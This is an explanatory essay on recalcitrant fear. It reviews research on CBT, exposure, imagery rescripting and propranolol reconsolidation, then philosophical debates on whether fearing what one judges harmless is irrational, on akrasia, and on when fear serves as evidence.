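Researchers can test whether the cognitive parts of CBT add anything by comparing the treatment with and without them. Longmore and Worrell (2007) reviewed such studies in *Do we need to challenge thoughts in cognitive behavior therapy?* They found little evidence that the cognitive parts made the treatment more effective or that changes in thinking caused patients to improve. They rejected another criticism of CBT, that patients get better before the therapist has started working on their thoughts, because the evidence for it was too weak.

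Hofmann (2008), in *Common misconceptions about cognitive mediation of treatment change*, replied that Worrell and Longmore had misunderstood how to test whether a change in thinking leads to improvement. A treatment that never mentions thoughts can still change them, so two treatments may do equally well because both change beliefs. Worrell and Longmore (2008), in *Challenging Hofmann's negative thoughts*, answered that he had misrepresented their argument. They were asking whether therapists need to dispute thoughts directly, which can be unnecessary even if beliefs must change.

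Moorey thinks therapists should keep the technique. He cites a 1989 trial on social phobia in which restructuring and exposure together did better than either alone. In post-traumatic stress disorder, he reports, some trials found the two equal, some favoured exposure and some favoured the combination. He also argues that a therapist can hardly persuade a patient to go into the shop without discussing what she believes will happen there. This is a good reason to talk to patients, but it treats talk as an aid to exposure. Moorey concedes there is little evidence that skilful questioning works better than simply explaining things.

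A few studies have compared thought records with behavioural experiments. In 2003, James Bennett-Levy asked therapists in training to try both on themselves. Their ratings and comments supported Teasdale's idea that thought records mostly change factual meaning, while experiments change the felt sense of a situation. But the trainees were not patients, and some may have known the theory. In 2012, Freda McManus and colleagues compared the two methods in non-clinical volunteers. Both methods weakened the targeted belief, and the experiments worked slightly better.

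Warnock-Parkes and colleagues, who helped to develop these treatments, add that patients in a recent trial of cognitive therapy for social anxiety did an average of 13.5 experiments in their sessions. They also report that the trials with the best results tended to include more experiments, though trials can also differ in other ways, such as the therapists' experience. *Efficacy of Behavioral Experiments in Cognitive Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder*, the plan for a trial in which some patients would have the therapy without the experiments, describes that trial as the first to measure what the experiments add.

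### A second memory

In 2014 the American psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues offered an influential explanation of why going to the shop might help, and why the help so often wears off. On their inhibitory learning account, the patient forms a second memory during exposure, in which the shop is safe. This memory holds back the frightening one but does not erase the link between the shop and disaster. Brewin's idea of competing memories is similar, but Craske drew hers from experiments on extinction.

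The account explains why fear can return after successful treatment. The safety memory depends more than the fear memory does on where and when the person learned it, so someone who has got used to spiders in a clinic may still be frightened by one in her bathroom. In 2002, Jayson Mystkowski, Craske and a colleague found that people treated for a fear of spiders had more of their fear come back if they were tested in a different place from where they were treated. Fear may also return after a long gap or a new fright, as it did when the volunteers in Bochum received surprise shocks.

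Craske therefore advises patients to practise in different places and with different spiders, and to give up their precautions. Above all, the therapist should surprise the patient, by asking what she expects to happen and designing the exposure so that it plainly doesn't. The size of the surprise matters more than how far her anxiety falls during the session.

For the same reason, Craske and colleagues advised therapists not to talk patients out of their predictions beforehand. Suppose, as in the example of the handbag and the pills, that each uneventful trip corrects a tenth of the difference between what the patient expects and what happens. If she is 60 per cent sure that she will faint, one trip lowers the figure by 6 points to 54. If the therapist first talks her down to 20 per cent, the trip lowers it by only 2 points, to 18. She learns less from the trip but still ends up less convinced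 that she will faint. The advice therefore makes sense only if an expectation lowered by talk rises again more easily than one lowered by experience. The experiments on instructed extinction give this assumption some support, since the calming effect of an announcement often wore off within a day.

Sara Scheveneels and colleagues tested the advice in 2019. People who were afraid of public speaking gave speeches to an audience in virtual reality. Some were told beforehand that the audience could not do the things they feared, which should have reduced any surprise. Their fear fell as much as that of the other participants, and the paper's title includes the phrase "No Role for Expectancy Violation". A virtual audience may not be very surprising anyway, because most people know that it cannot despise them. The result still casts some doubt on the claim that surprise produces the benefit. It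 also suggests that giving people some accurate information beforehand does no harm, although in the Bochum experiment an announcement after the session had a more lasting effect.

Recalcitrant fear is a harder case for Craske's account. If the woman with the spider doesn't expect it to hurt her, an hour without harm won't surprise her, and the account seems to imply that she will learn nothing. A therapist would have to look for another prediction, perhaps that the spider will run up her arm, or that she will be unable to stand beside it for a whole minute. She may well hold such predictions, since most frightened people in the Amsterdam studies dreaded their own feelings more than the animal.

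Virtual reality provides a purer example of the same problem. In a 2018 trial with 100 participants, Daniel Freeman and colleagues treated people who were afraid of heights by sending them up a virtual building. According to Elsey, the programme told patients that people fear heights because they think something bad will happen. But the patients knew they were standing on an ordinary floor. Their fear of heights fell much more than that of people who did not receive the treatment. They can hardly have learned that they would not fall, since there was no real drop. They may have learned that the feeling was bearable or that it passed, or the sight of a drop may have become less frightening without their learning any fact.

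### Working on the felt sense

Therapists who accept that meaning has several levels want to change the level that carries the feeling. *What changes in cognitive therapy* describes a man who had grown up almost entirely among boys and believed that women were fickle and toyed with men. After many sessions, he understood that women had the same hopes and fears as he did, but he didn't feel it until he had spent a lot of time with women outside the clinic. The paper recommends starting with behaviour and letting the change in thinking follow. However, ordinary experience can be slow, and some of the memories behind a fear are of events long past.

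Imagery rescripting works on such memories directly. The patient recalls a bad memory and then imagines it going differently. Jane might picture the dog that bit her in childhood running at her, then picture her adult self stepping in to call it off and comfort the child. She knows this never happened, so the exercise gives her no new evidence about dogs, and if it helps, it does not do so through argument in the usual sense.

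In 2017, Nexhmedin Morina, Jaap Lancee and Arnoud Arntz combined 19 trials of imagery rescripting, only seven of them randomised. Most of the 363 patients had post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety. Patients improved by 1.22 standard deviations during treatment. Their advantage over people who had no active treatment was 0.90 standard deviations, which is a better measure of the treatment's effect because many people improve on their own.

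Rescripting is not clearly better than more verbal methods. Moorey cites a 2016 study of social anxiety in which both rescripting and cognitive restructuring worked, though restructuring may have done more to reduce the fear of being judged badly. That fear involves a fairly definite prediction about what others think, so it is a natural target for argument. Still, the recent trial on fear of failure suggests that rescripting may do more than make people face a bad memory.

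In chair work, patients act out a conversation. The woman at the checkout might sit in one chair and speak as her fear, warning that she is about to collapse, then move to another chair and answer. Pugh (2019), in *A little less talk, a little more action*, argues that thought challenging sometimes fails to change the structures that produce emotion, and that acting out the conflict may change them more effectively. His paper is a guide for therapists and does not test the method.

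Irismar de Oliveira and colleagues tested a similar method in 2012. Thirty-six people with social phobia used either ordinary thought records with some related exercises, or a version in which the patient puts a belief about himself on trial and argues as both prosecutor and defender. Both groups improved, but the courtroom group did better on two of the measures, fear of being judged badly and social avoidance. The trial was small. Patients in both groups weighed the evidence for and against a belief, so the courtroom group's advantage may show only that people think harder about an argument when they have to perform it.

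Teasdale also thought words could help. Moorey explains that, in Teasdale's view, cognitive therapy for panic could work at the level of felt meaning because it gives patients a new way of seeing their symptoms. A patient who comes to see her racing heart as a sign of anxiety understands the whole situation differently, and a list of separate reasons why she won't faint may never produce that change.

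### Rewriting the old memory

Craske and Brewin both assume that the frightening memory survives treatment, but some memory researchers think a treatment could alter it. In their theory, recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, and the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. A drug that interferes with this storage should weaken the memory permanently. Karim Nader and colleagues found in 2000 that this happened to learned fear in rats.

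In 2009, Merel Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet tested whether propranolol, a beta-blocker, could weaken a learned fear in people. Volunteers learned to fear a picture that came with a shock, took the drug the next day and then saw the picture again. A day later, a noise during the picture no longer made them blink harder, but they expected a shock as much as volunteers given a placebo. This is the reverse of recalcitrant fear, because they judged that there was danger but did not show the heightened startle reflex that goes with fear.

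Soeter and Kindt (2015) then gave propranolol to people who had long been afraid of spiders. Fifteen of them spent two minutes close to a tarantula and then took 40 milligrams of the drug. Another 15 did the same but took a placebo, and a third group of 15 took propranolol without seeing the spider. At the first test after treatment, the people who had taken the drug after the encounter approached a spider, and they were still willing to a year later. The other two groups went on avoiding spiders. The drug cannot have worked by slowing people's hearts during the tests, because it had left their bodies by then.

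The treated people's approach behaviour changed at once, but they still described themselves as just as afraid of spiders as before. Their answers on questionnaires improved only several months later. Soeter and Kindt concluded that fearful behaviour can change without any prior change in how people think about spiders. Perhaps the participants revised their opinion of themselves after noticing that they no longer ran away. The psychologist Nicholas Hobbs suggested in 1962 that insight usually results from new behaviour.

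These results would be strong evidence for two separate systems if they held up, but later attempts have mostly been disappointing. In 2020, Kindt's group reported a study of 60 people who were afraid of public speaking. They prepared a speech, spoke for zero to nine minutes, and then took propranolol or a placebo. Their anxiety fell, but the drug did no better than the placebo at any speech length. In 2022, the same laboratory failed to reproduce one of its own conditioning experiments with propranolol, but the failure was hard to interpret because the comparison groups had also lost most of their learned fear.

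A version without drugs has done no better. In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported that learned fear did not return if volunteers saw the shock signal once, waited ten minutes and then went through extinction. In 2020, Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues in Leuven repeated the experiment under a plan they had registered in advance and found no lasting benefit.

Supporters of the theory reply that a memory becomes unstable only under certain conditions, such as when the reminder contains the right amount of surprise. They may be right, but nobody can independently tell whether a person's memory has become unstable, so researchers can blame the reminder for any failure. The 2015 result is striking, but it came from 45 people, and researchers still need a way to specify the right reminder in advance.

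### What a successful treatment shows

Even if standing beside a spider ends a fear that reading about spiders doesn't, the fear may still have depended on belief, because experience is one of the main ways people acquire beliefs. Ougrin points out that exposure can change what patients think without any discussion of their thoughts, and that beliefs also change in patients who only take medication. In depression, too, *One year follow-up and mediation in cognitive behavioral therapy* concludes that a change in unhelpful beliefs is not specific to CBT.

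Studies of timing should help show whether changing a belief causes improvement, because the belief would have to change first. *Mediating Mechanisms in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Childhood OCD* followed 58 children and adolescents through sixteen weekly sessions that combined exposure with cognitive therapy. Changes in OCD severity accounted for 43 per cent of the change in beliefs in the first half of treatment and 36 per cent in the second. The connection held only within each half, and neither change predicted the other in a later period, so the study does not establish which came first. The measurements were about eight weeks apart, too far apart to show whether a belief changed a few days before a compulsion weakened.

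Other results suggest that changes in thinking do help patients improve. *Mediators of outcome in adolescent psychotherapy* counted 80 tests of whether some change in thinking explained why young people improved, and 57 of them were statistically significant. This count probably overstates the support for the theory, because researchers are more likely to publish a test that worked. Andre Pittig and colleagues provided better evidence in 2023, from 8,484 exposure exercises done by 605 patients with anxiety disorders. Patients whose expectations of harm changed more tended to improve more. But many of these patients did expect harm, so their fears may not have been recalcitrant.

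Every theory in the dispute can therefore explain why exposure works. Beck can say that the woman at the checkout no longer believes she will faint, and a perceptualist can say that the shop no longer looks dangerous to her. Mitchell and his colleagues can say that she expects disaster less, and Brewin can say that a new memory now comes to mind first. A trial that measures only whether she can do her shopping cannot distinguish between these explanations.

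The woman with the spider would make a better test, because her opinion was right from the start. Before treatment, researchers could ask her to bet on whether the spider will bite, whether it will run onto her hand and whether she will be able to stand beside it for a minute, then repeat the bets once she can pick it up. If only her bet about herself has changed, she has learned only about her own fear. If none of the bets has changed, a single-process theorist would have to show that she now thinks a spider on her hand would be less horrible, and that she came to think so before she stopped being afraid.

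## Is it irrational to feel a fear you judge unfounded?

Suppose the woman with the spider never has treatment and goes on trembling at spiders she knows are harmless. Many philosophers would call her at least a little irrational. But nobody criticises a person for still seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal after measuring them. If fear is much like seeing, as perceptualists say, it is hard to say what she is doing wrong. On the judgementalist view, her error is serious, because she judges a spider in plain view to be both dangerous and harmless.

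Bennett Helm and Michael Brady think that someone who fears what she judges to be harmless is less irrational than someone with contradictory beliefs, but more irrational than someone looking at an illusion. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such a fear, and some deny that anything is.

### Two accounts of the fault

Helm's argument runs roughly like this.

1. When the woman fears a spider she judges harmless, her fear and her judgement are in rational conflict.
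2. If fear did not commit her to any view of the spider, there would be no such conflict, just as there is none between the look of the lines and the measurement.
3. If fear committed her in the way a judgement does, she would be contradicting herself, and she is much easier to understand than that.
4. So fear commits her to a view of the spider in some other way.

Helm calls this other way passive assent. Grzankowski explains it with the example of a growling dog. Someone who fears the dog ought also to believe it might hurt her, want not to be hurt, and feel relieved when it leaves. Together these attitudes show that she values her safety, and having one of them commits her to the rest. According to a review of his book *Emotional Reason* in Metapsychology, Helm calls emotions "felt evaluations".

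The woman with the spider shows part of this pattern, since she is relieved when her neighbour carries the spider out. But Brady objects that the relief makes matters worse. By her own account she was never in danger, so she now has two emotions that conflict with her judgement.

Grzankowski objects that nobody has found another attitude that works like passive assent. Beliefs and assertions conflict with a judgement too strongly, and desires, hopes and perceptions do not conflict with it in the right way. Dunkley Smith (2018) argues in *In defense of the argument for emotional assent* that only this special kind of assent can explain the irrationality. That may be right, since emotions could be the only attitudes that involve it. But then "passive assent" is mostly a name for the conflict that Helm wanted to explain.

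On Brady's own account, from 2009, fear holds a person's attention, gets her body ready to flee, and inclines her to accept that the thing in front of her is dangerous. Someone who judges her fear unfounded has already considered and rejected that idea. Brady concludes that she is irrational in two ways. She is inclined, without any new evidence, to accept something she has ruled out, and she is putting effort into something she herself thinks pointless, like someone preparing for a race she sees no need to run.

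The earlier dispute about whether a bent-looking stick can also hold attention concerned Brady's explanation of why illusions are different. Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, attacks the other half of his case, the claim that an inclination can be irrational by itself. A person watching a campfire may briefly feel like putting a hand in the flames. Acting on the impulse would be irrational, but having it and ignoring it seems all right. Similarly, a frightened passenger who boards the plane and makes himself read a book seems to deserve credit for his rationality.

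Brady could answer that the impulse at the campfire passes in a second, whereas the woman keeps watching the spider for ten minutes. That does make her fear more wasteful. Grzankowski replies that waste is the wrong kind of fault, because people notice an inconsistency in such cases, and someone can be wasteful without being inconsistent.

### Is the feeling innocent?

Döring (2015), in *What's Wrong With Recalcitrant Emotions?*, concludes that merely having such a fear is not irrational. She treats rationality as coherence and considers two requirements. The consistency principle forbids judging both that something is so and that it is not. The enkratic principle requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. The woman does not break either principle by trembling. She would break the first if her fear led her to also judge that the spider was dangerous, and the second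 if it stopped her from intending to do what she thought she ought to do. Döring adds that requiring people's emotions always to match their judgements would be counterproductive.

Armitage agrees that the feeling itself is not irrational but thinks that Döring has missed a common way of giving in to it. A nervous flyer may spend the flight working out which exit he would use in a crash. He need not judge that the plane will crash, so he does not contradict himself, but he is treating a crash as something to plan for. Armitage calls this accepting a proposition, which means treating it as true without necessarily believing it.

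People often have good reasons to plan as if something they don't believe were true. An engineer may design a bridge as if every lorry on it will be fully loaded, because the bridge could collapse if she assumed less and was wrong. The flyer thinks he has no such reason, so Armitage considers his reasoning irrational in a practical way. But a little planning for unlikely disasters is sensible, and airlines ask every passenger to note the nearest exit. The flyer's fault must therefore lie in how long he goes on planning, or in planning when he has already decided that it is pointless.

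If Döring and Armitage are right, the woman is not irrational while she stands trembling at the door, but she becomes irrational once she starts planning how to seal the skirting boards. Many people would still feel that something is wrong before that point.

### A fault she could put right

Christine Tappolet thinks that perceptualists can explain the feeling that such a fear is unreasonable. D'Arms and Jacobson had suggested that people call a fear unreasonable because they have some rational control over their emotions. Tappolet thinks that this control is slight while the fear lasts, since a frightened person can take deep breaths but cannot decide to be calm. But the tendency to become afraid changes with learning and surroundings, sometimes a great deal, and exposure therapy makes use of this.

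On Tappolet's account, calling a fear irrational means that something is wrong with the system that produced it and that the person ought to do something about it. This makes sense only if the person can. Nobody can hope to see the Müller-Lyer lines as equal, she says, so nobody demands that we do.

That last claim is too strong. In 1950 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler and a colleague reported that the illusion could fade over many trials. Tappolet could still argue that fears are much easier to change than sight, or that retraining one's eyes to see two lines correctly would be a waste of time. But if the effort and benefit of retraining matter, whether the woman is irrational depends on how often she meets spiders. If she sees two a year and her neighbour is happy to help, therapy may not be worth her time.

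Tappolet's account also gives an odd result for someone halfway through treatment, who is doing all that anyone could ask but still trembles at something she judges harmless. If there is a rational fault in the trembling itself, this person has it as much as anyone. Tappolet explains well why people should work on such fears, but she does not quite explain what is wrong with having one.

### A pair that cannot both be right

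Grzankowski looks for the fault in the combination of fear and judgement, without assuming that fear is a kind of belief or perception. A judgement ought to be true, and fear ought to be of something dangerous. So when someone fears a thing they judge harmless, either it is dangerous and the judgement is false, or it is harmless and the fear is misplaced.

- If the spider is dangerous, the woman's judgement is false.
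- If the spider is not dangerous, her fear does not fit its object.

So the fear and the judgement cannot both be correct, whatever the spider is like. Grzankowski calls such a pair a misfit. A misfit arises only when the judgement denies the property that the emotion requires. If a man fears a dog and judges that it has never wronged him, his fear and judgement do not conflict, because a dog can be dangerous without having wronged him. If he were angry with the dog, the same judgement would create a misfit, because anger requires a wrong just as fear requires danger.

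The account also covers brief fears, such as fright at a snake that turns out to be a harmless mimic. It does not depend on whether fear has sentence-like content that could contradict the judgement, so philosophers with very different theories of emotion can accept it.

There is reason to doubt that Grzankowski's argument settles the matter, because the same reasoning seems to apply to the Müller-Lyer lines. Either the lines are unequal and the measurement is wrong, or they are equal and the way they look is wrong. Grzankowski could reply that a misleading look, unlike an unfitting fear, breaks no rule that an observer ought to follow. But that reply assumes the difference between seeing and fearing that needed to be explained.

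The other reason is the preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965 and Pendoley used in her defence of judgementalism. An author who believes every sentence in her book, but also believes that the book contains a mistake, must be wrong somewhere, yet she seems quite rational. So a guaranteed error is not always a sign of irrationality. The woman's case is still worse than the author's, because the woman knows exactly where her error lies.

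### Too many rules to break

Philosophers have required any theory of emotion to account for the irrationality of recalcitrant fear. By this test, judgementalism implies too much irrationality and perceptualism too little. Majeed suspects that this whole approach is confused, since to use the test philosophers would need to know how much irrationality is the right amount.

He gives two reasons why they do not. The phrase "recalcitrant emotion" covers both fears with no judgement behind them and fears that may be based on a hidden judgement. Both kinds conflict with what the person says, but the second is closer to self-contradiction and so more irrational. The woman may not know which kind she has.

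Majeed also considers five rules that such a fear might break, two from Döring and three from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. The table applies them to the woman at the door.

| Rule | What it requires | Does the woman break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Not judging that something is so and also that it is not | Only if fear includes a judgement |
| Enkratic | Intending to do what one believes one ought to do | Only if she thinks she ought to go in and does not intend to |
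| Cognitive | An emotion that represents the world accurately | Yes, because the spider is harmless |
| Strategic | An emotion that does its job | Probably, if the job of fear is to direct attention to real threats |
| Axiological | An emotion that suits the kind of situation in which people learn it | Unclear, especially if she learned fear from a parent who screamed at spiders |

The answers can also depend on whose point of view one takes. Majeed imagines a man on safari who wrongly decides that a lion is tame and is afraid of it anyway. His fear is working as it should, but he may scold himself for being irrational. Majeed counts at least ten ways such a fear might seem irrational, because there are five rules and a person may break each one either in fact or only in his own eyes.

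Philosophers cannot tell from their feeling that "something is wrong" with the woman which of these they are responding to. Majeed therefore thinks the feeling cannot show that one theory of emotion is better than another, at least until philosophers agree on which rules apply to emotions. He makes an exception for judgementalism, which he thinks has a real problem because it implies that everyone with such a fear contradicts themselves.

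Majeed seems right that a vague impression cannot support such precise conclusions. But he also accepts that only the cognitive rule directly concerns a conflict between an emotion and a judgement. A philosopher who wants to understand that conflict, not how irrational the woman seems overall, can set the other rules aside, which leaves something close to Grzankowski's account.

### Staying out of the room

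Trembling with fear is different from acting on it. Suppose the woman has left a book on the living-room table. She decides that, all things considered, it would be better to go in and fetch it, but she stays in the hall. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Benbaji models recalcitrant fear on akrasia, but the likeness is only partial, because she chooses to stay in the hall but not to tremble.

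In his discussion of akrasia in book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares people in the grip of passion to people who are asleep, mad or drunk, who in a sense have knowledge but cannot use it. They may say the right words without understanding them, as a drunk man may recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. *Akrasia and the Emotions* reports the philosopher John Cottingham's criticism that this account still traces weakness to a defect in thinking and so underrates the emotions. The comparison with the drunk man also does not fit the woman very well, because she can explain to her neighbour why the spider is harmless and answer his questions.

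The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out the modern definition of akratic action, which the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave in 1970. A person acts akratically if she does something intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered.

Davidson also held that people want most what they judge best, and do what they want most if they believe they are free to. This seems to rule out akratic action. His answer is that judging an act better "all things considered" differs from judging it better outright. A detective may conclude that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Likewise, the woman may conclude that all her reasons favour fetching the book without concluding outright that fetching it is better. She has not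 contradicted herself, but she has broken the principle that people should do what they judge best on all the available reasons, and Davidson thinks this makes her irrational.

Critics reply that people can take the last step and still fail. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine and says he thinks it would be best to stop. Sam isn't waiting for more evidence, and the woman in the hall may be just as sure about the book.

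However, much avoidance is not akratic. If she expects ten minutes of trembling and decides the book can wait until morning, she is acting on her judgement. The people in the Amsterdam studies mostly dreaded their own feelings, so many of them may avoid spiders for a reason they would defend.

We can also ask whether she is free to go in. In *Autonomy and the Emotions* (2006), Tappolet asks this about a man with agoraphobia who misses an appointment. If his fear left him no choice, it is far from clear that he should be blamed. One way to tell whether he had a choice is to ask what he would do if more depended on it. The woman would probably run past the spider to reach a child in danger, as Gendler thinks she would cross a glass bridge. If so, she can enter the room, but it is much harder for her than for her neighbour, and a fair judge would take that into account.

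Davidson thought that an akratic person cannot make sense of her own action. Tappolet (2003), in *Emotions and the intelligibility of akratic action*, disagrees about cases that involve emotion. If fear is a perception of danger, the woman stays in the hall because the spider looks dangerous to her, which is an understandable reason. Tappolet finds "cool" akrasia, which involves no emotion, much more puzzling and is not sure that it exists.

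The British philosopher J. L. Austin described a possible example, in which he takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert meant to provide one for each person at the table. He observed that people often give in to temptation calmly. But he did want the ice cream, and Tappolet could say that his attraction to it was a quiet emotion.

### When the feeling is right

In the cases so far, the judgement has been correct and the fear mistaken. But the fear can be correct and the judgement mistaken, as with the man who thinks the lion is tame. If his fear makes him run, he acts against his better judgement and saves his life.

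The most famous example concerns sympathy. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses the chapter of Mark Twain's novel in which Huck, a white boy in the slave-owning South, is helping his friend Jim to escape. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. He sets off in the canoe to report Jim, but feels sick when Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says white. Afterwards he despises himself for lacking the courage to do what he thinks is right.

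Bennett points out that all of Huck's arguments, which concern property and gratitude, are on the side of his conscience. His sympathy merely weakens his resolve, yet it is right and his principles are terrible. Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps and praised his men for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent". Himmler suffered nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor put down to a divided mind. He treated his revulsion as a burden to bear, when it should have made him doubt his principles.

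Sympathy is not always a better guide. Bennett also describes a mother whose sick child screams when the doctor approaches. If she gave in to her feelings, she would keep the doctor away. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn*, a reply published in 1975, takes Bennett to hold that a victory of sympathy over morality may be good but is also a victory of irrationality over reason.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks a person can act rationally against her own better judgement, because "an agent's best judgment is just another belief". Her example is Emily, who has always thought that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is restless and sad, has little talent for the work and is unlike the people who thrive on it. Each time she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. If she leaves one day on impulse, she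 does what most of her beliefs and desires support, though she cannot explain it.

Defenders of the traditional view can grant that Emily was right to leave, but they answer that she still reasons badly because she ignores her own conclusion about what her reasons favour. The disagreement is partly about whether "rational" describes how a person decides or how well her action fits her reasons. But the traditional view does bring out a practical problem. If Emily cannot tell why this impulse was a good one, she cannot tell whether to trust the next.

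### When a fear is evidence

Someone who fears a thing she judges safe is in Emily's position. Her fear might be left over from childhood, or she might have noticed something she has not yet put into words.

According to the reactive theory, people must already be aware of a danger before they fear it, so fear could never give them new information. Díaz and Tappolet reject that requirement. But even if it holds, a person can register a danger without being able to say so, and her fear may be the first sign that she has registered it.

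Whether a person's fear is a good sign of danger depends on how she came to have it. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied firefighters and other experts, agreed on two conditions for trusting a skilled person's intuition. The situation must contain regular clues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them, with feedback that showed whether she was right.

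Klein's best-known case meets both conditions fairly well. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The room was hotter and quieter than he expected, he felt uneasy without knowing why, and he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards, because the main fire was in the basement. He had been in many burning houses and had seen how fires respond to water. This is only one story, though, and people rarely tell stories about uneasy feelings that came to nothing.

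Experience does not make a person's sense of danger reliable without feedback. A skier may have crossed hundreds of snowy slopes, but a dangerous slope usually does not slide on a given day, so her confidence may rest largely on luck. Fears that lead people to keep away also prevent feedback. A man who grew up hearing that some group of people is violent may feel afraid when one of them walks towards him at night. If he always crosses the road, he never finds out how often he was wrong.

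A fear learned in one place can also mislead in another. A soldier who served where bombs were hidden in roadside rubbish had good reason to fear a bag by the road. At home the same fear is almost always mistaken, even though he learned it from strong evidence.

To be useful, a fear must also distinguish dangerous things from harmless ones. The woman is afraid of every house spider she sees, so her fear tonight is no evidence of whether this one is dangerous. The same would be true if she moved to Sydney, where some spiders are deadly. She would sometimes be right to be afraid, but only by luck, because she would fear the harmless ones too. If she had handled spiders for years and one suddenly alarmed her, she would do well to step back and look again. That is different from the patients' habit of inferring danger from anxiety, because she would seldom be anxious around spiders.

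She should also ask where the opposing judgement comes from. Her belief that house spiders are harmless rests on the experience of many people, most of whom were not afraid when they formed it. Huck's belief that Jim was Miss Watson's property rested on what everyone around him said and nobody he knew had questioned. But he had spent days on a raft with Jim and knew how Jim had treated him, which gave his sympathy far better support than his conscience had, though he could not have said so.

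When a person cannot tell what is causing a fear, checking again often takes little effort. A climber who feels uneasy about a knot she has already checked can check it once more in a few seconds, and doing so might save her life. If the knot is sound and she is still uneasy, the unease gives her no new reason to check a third time.
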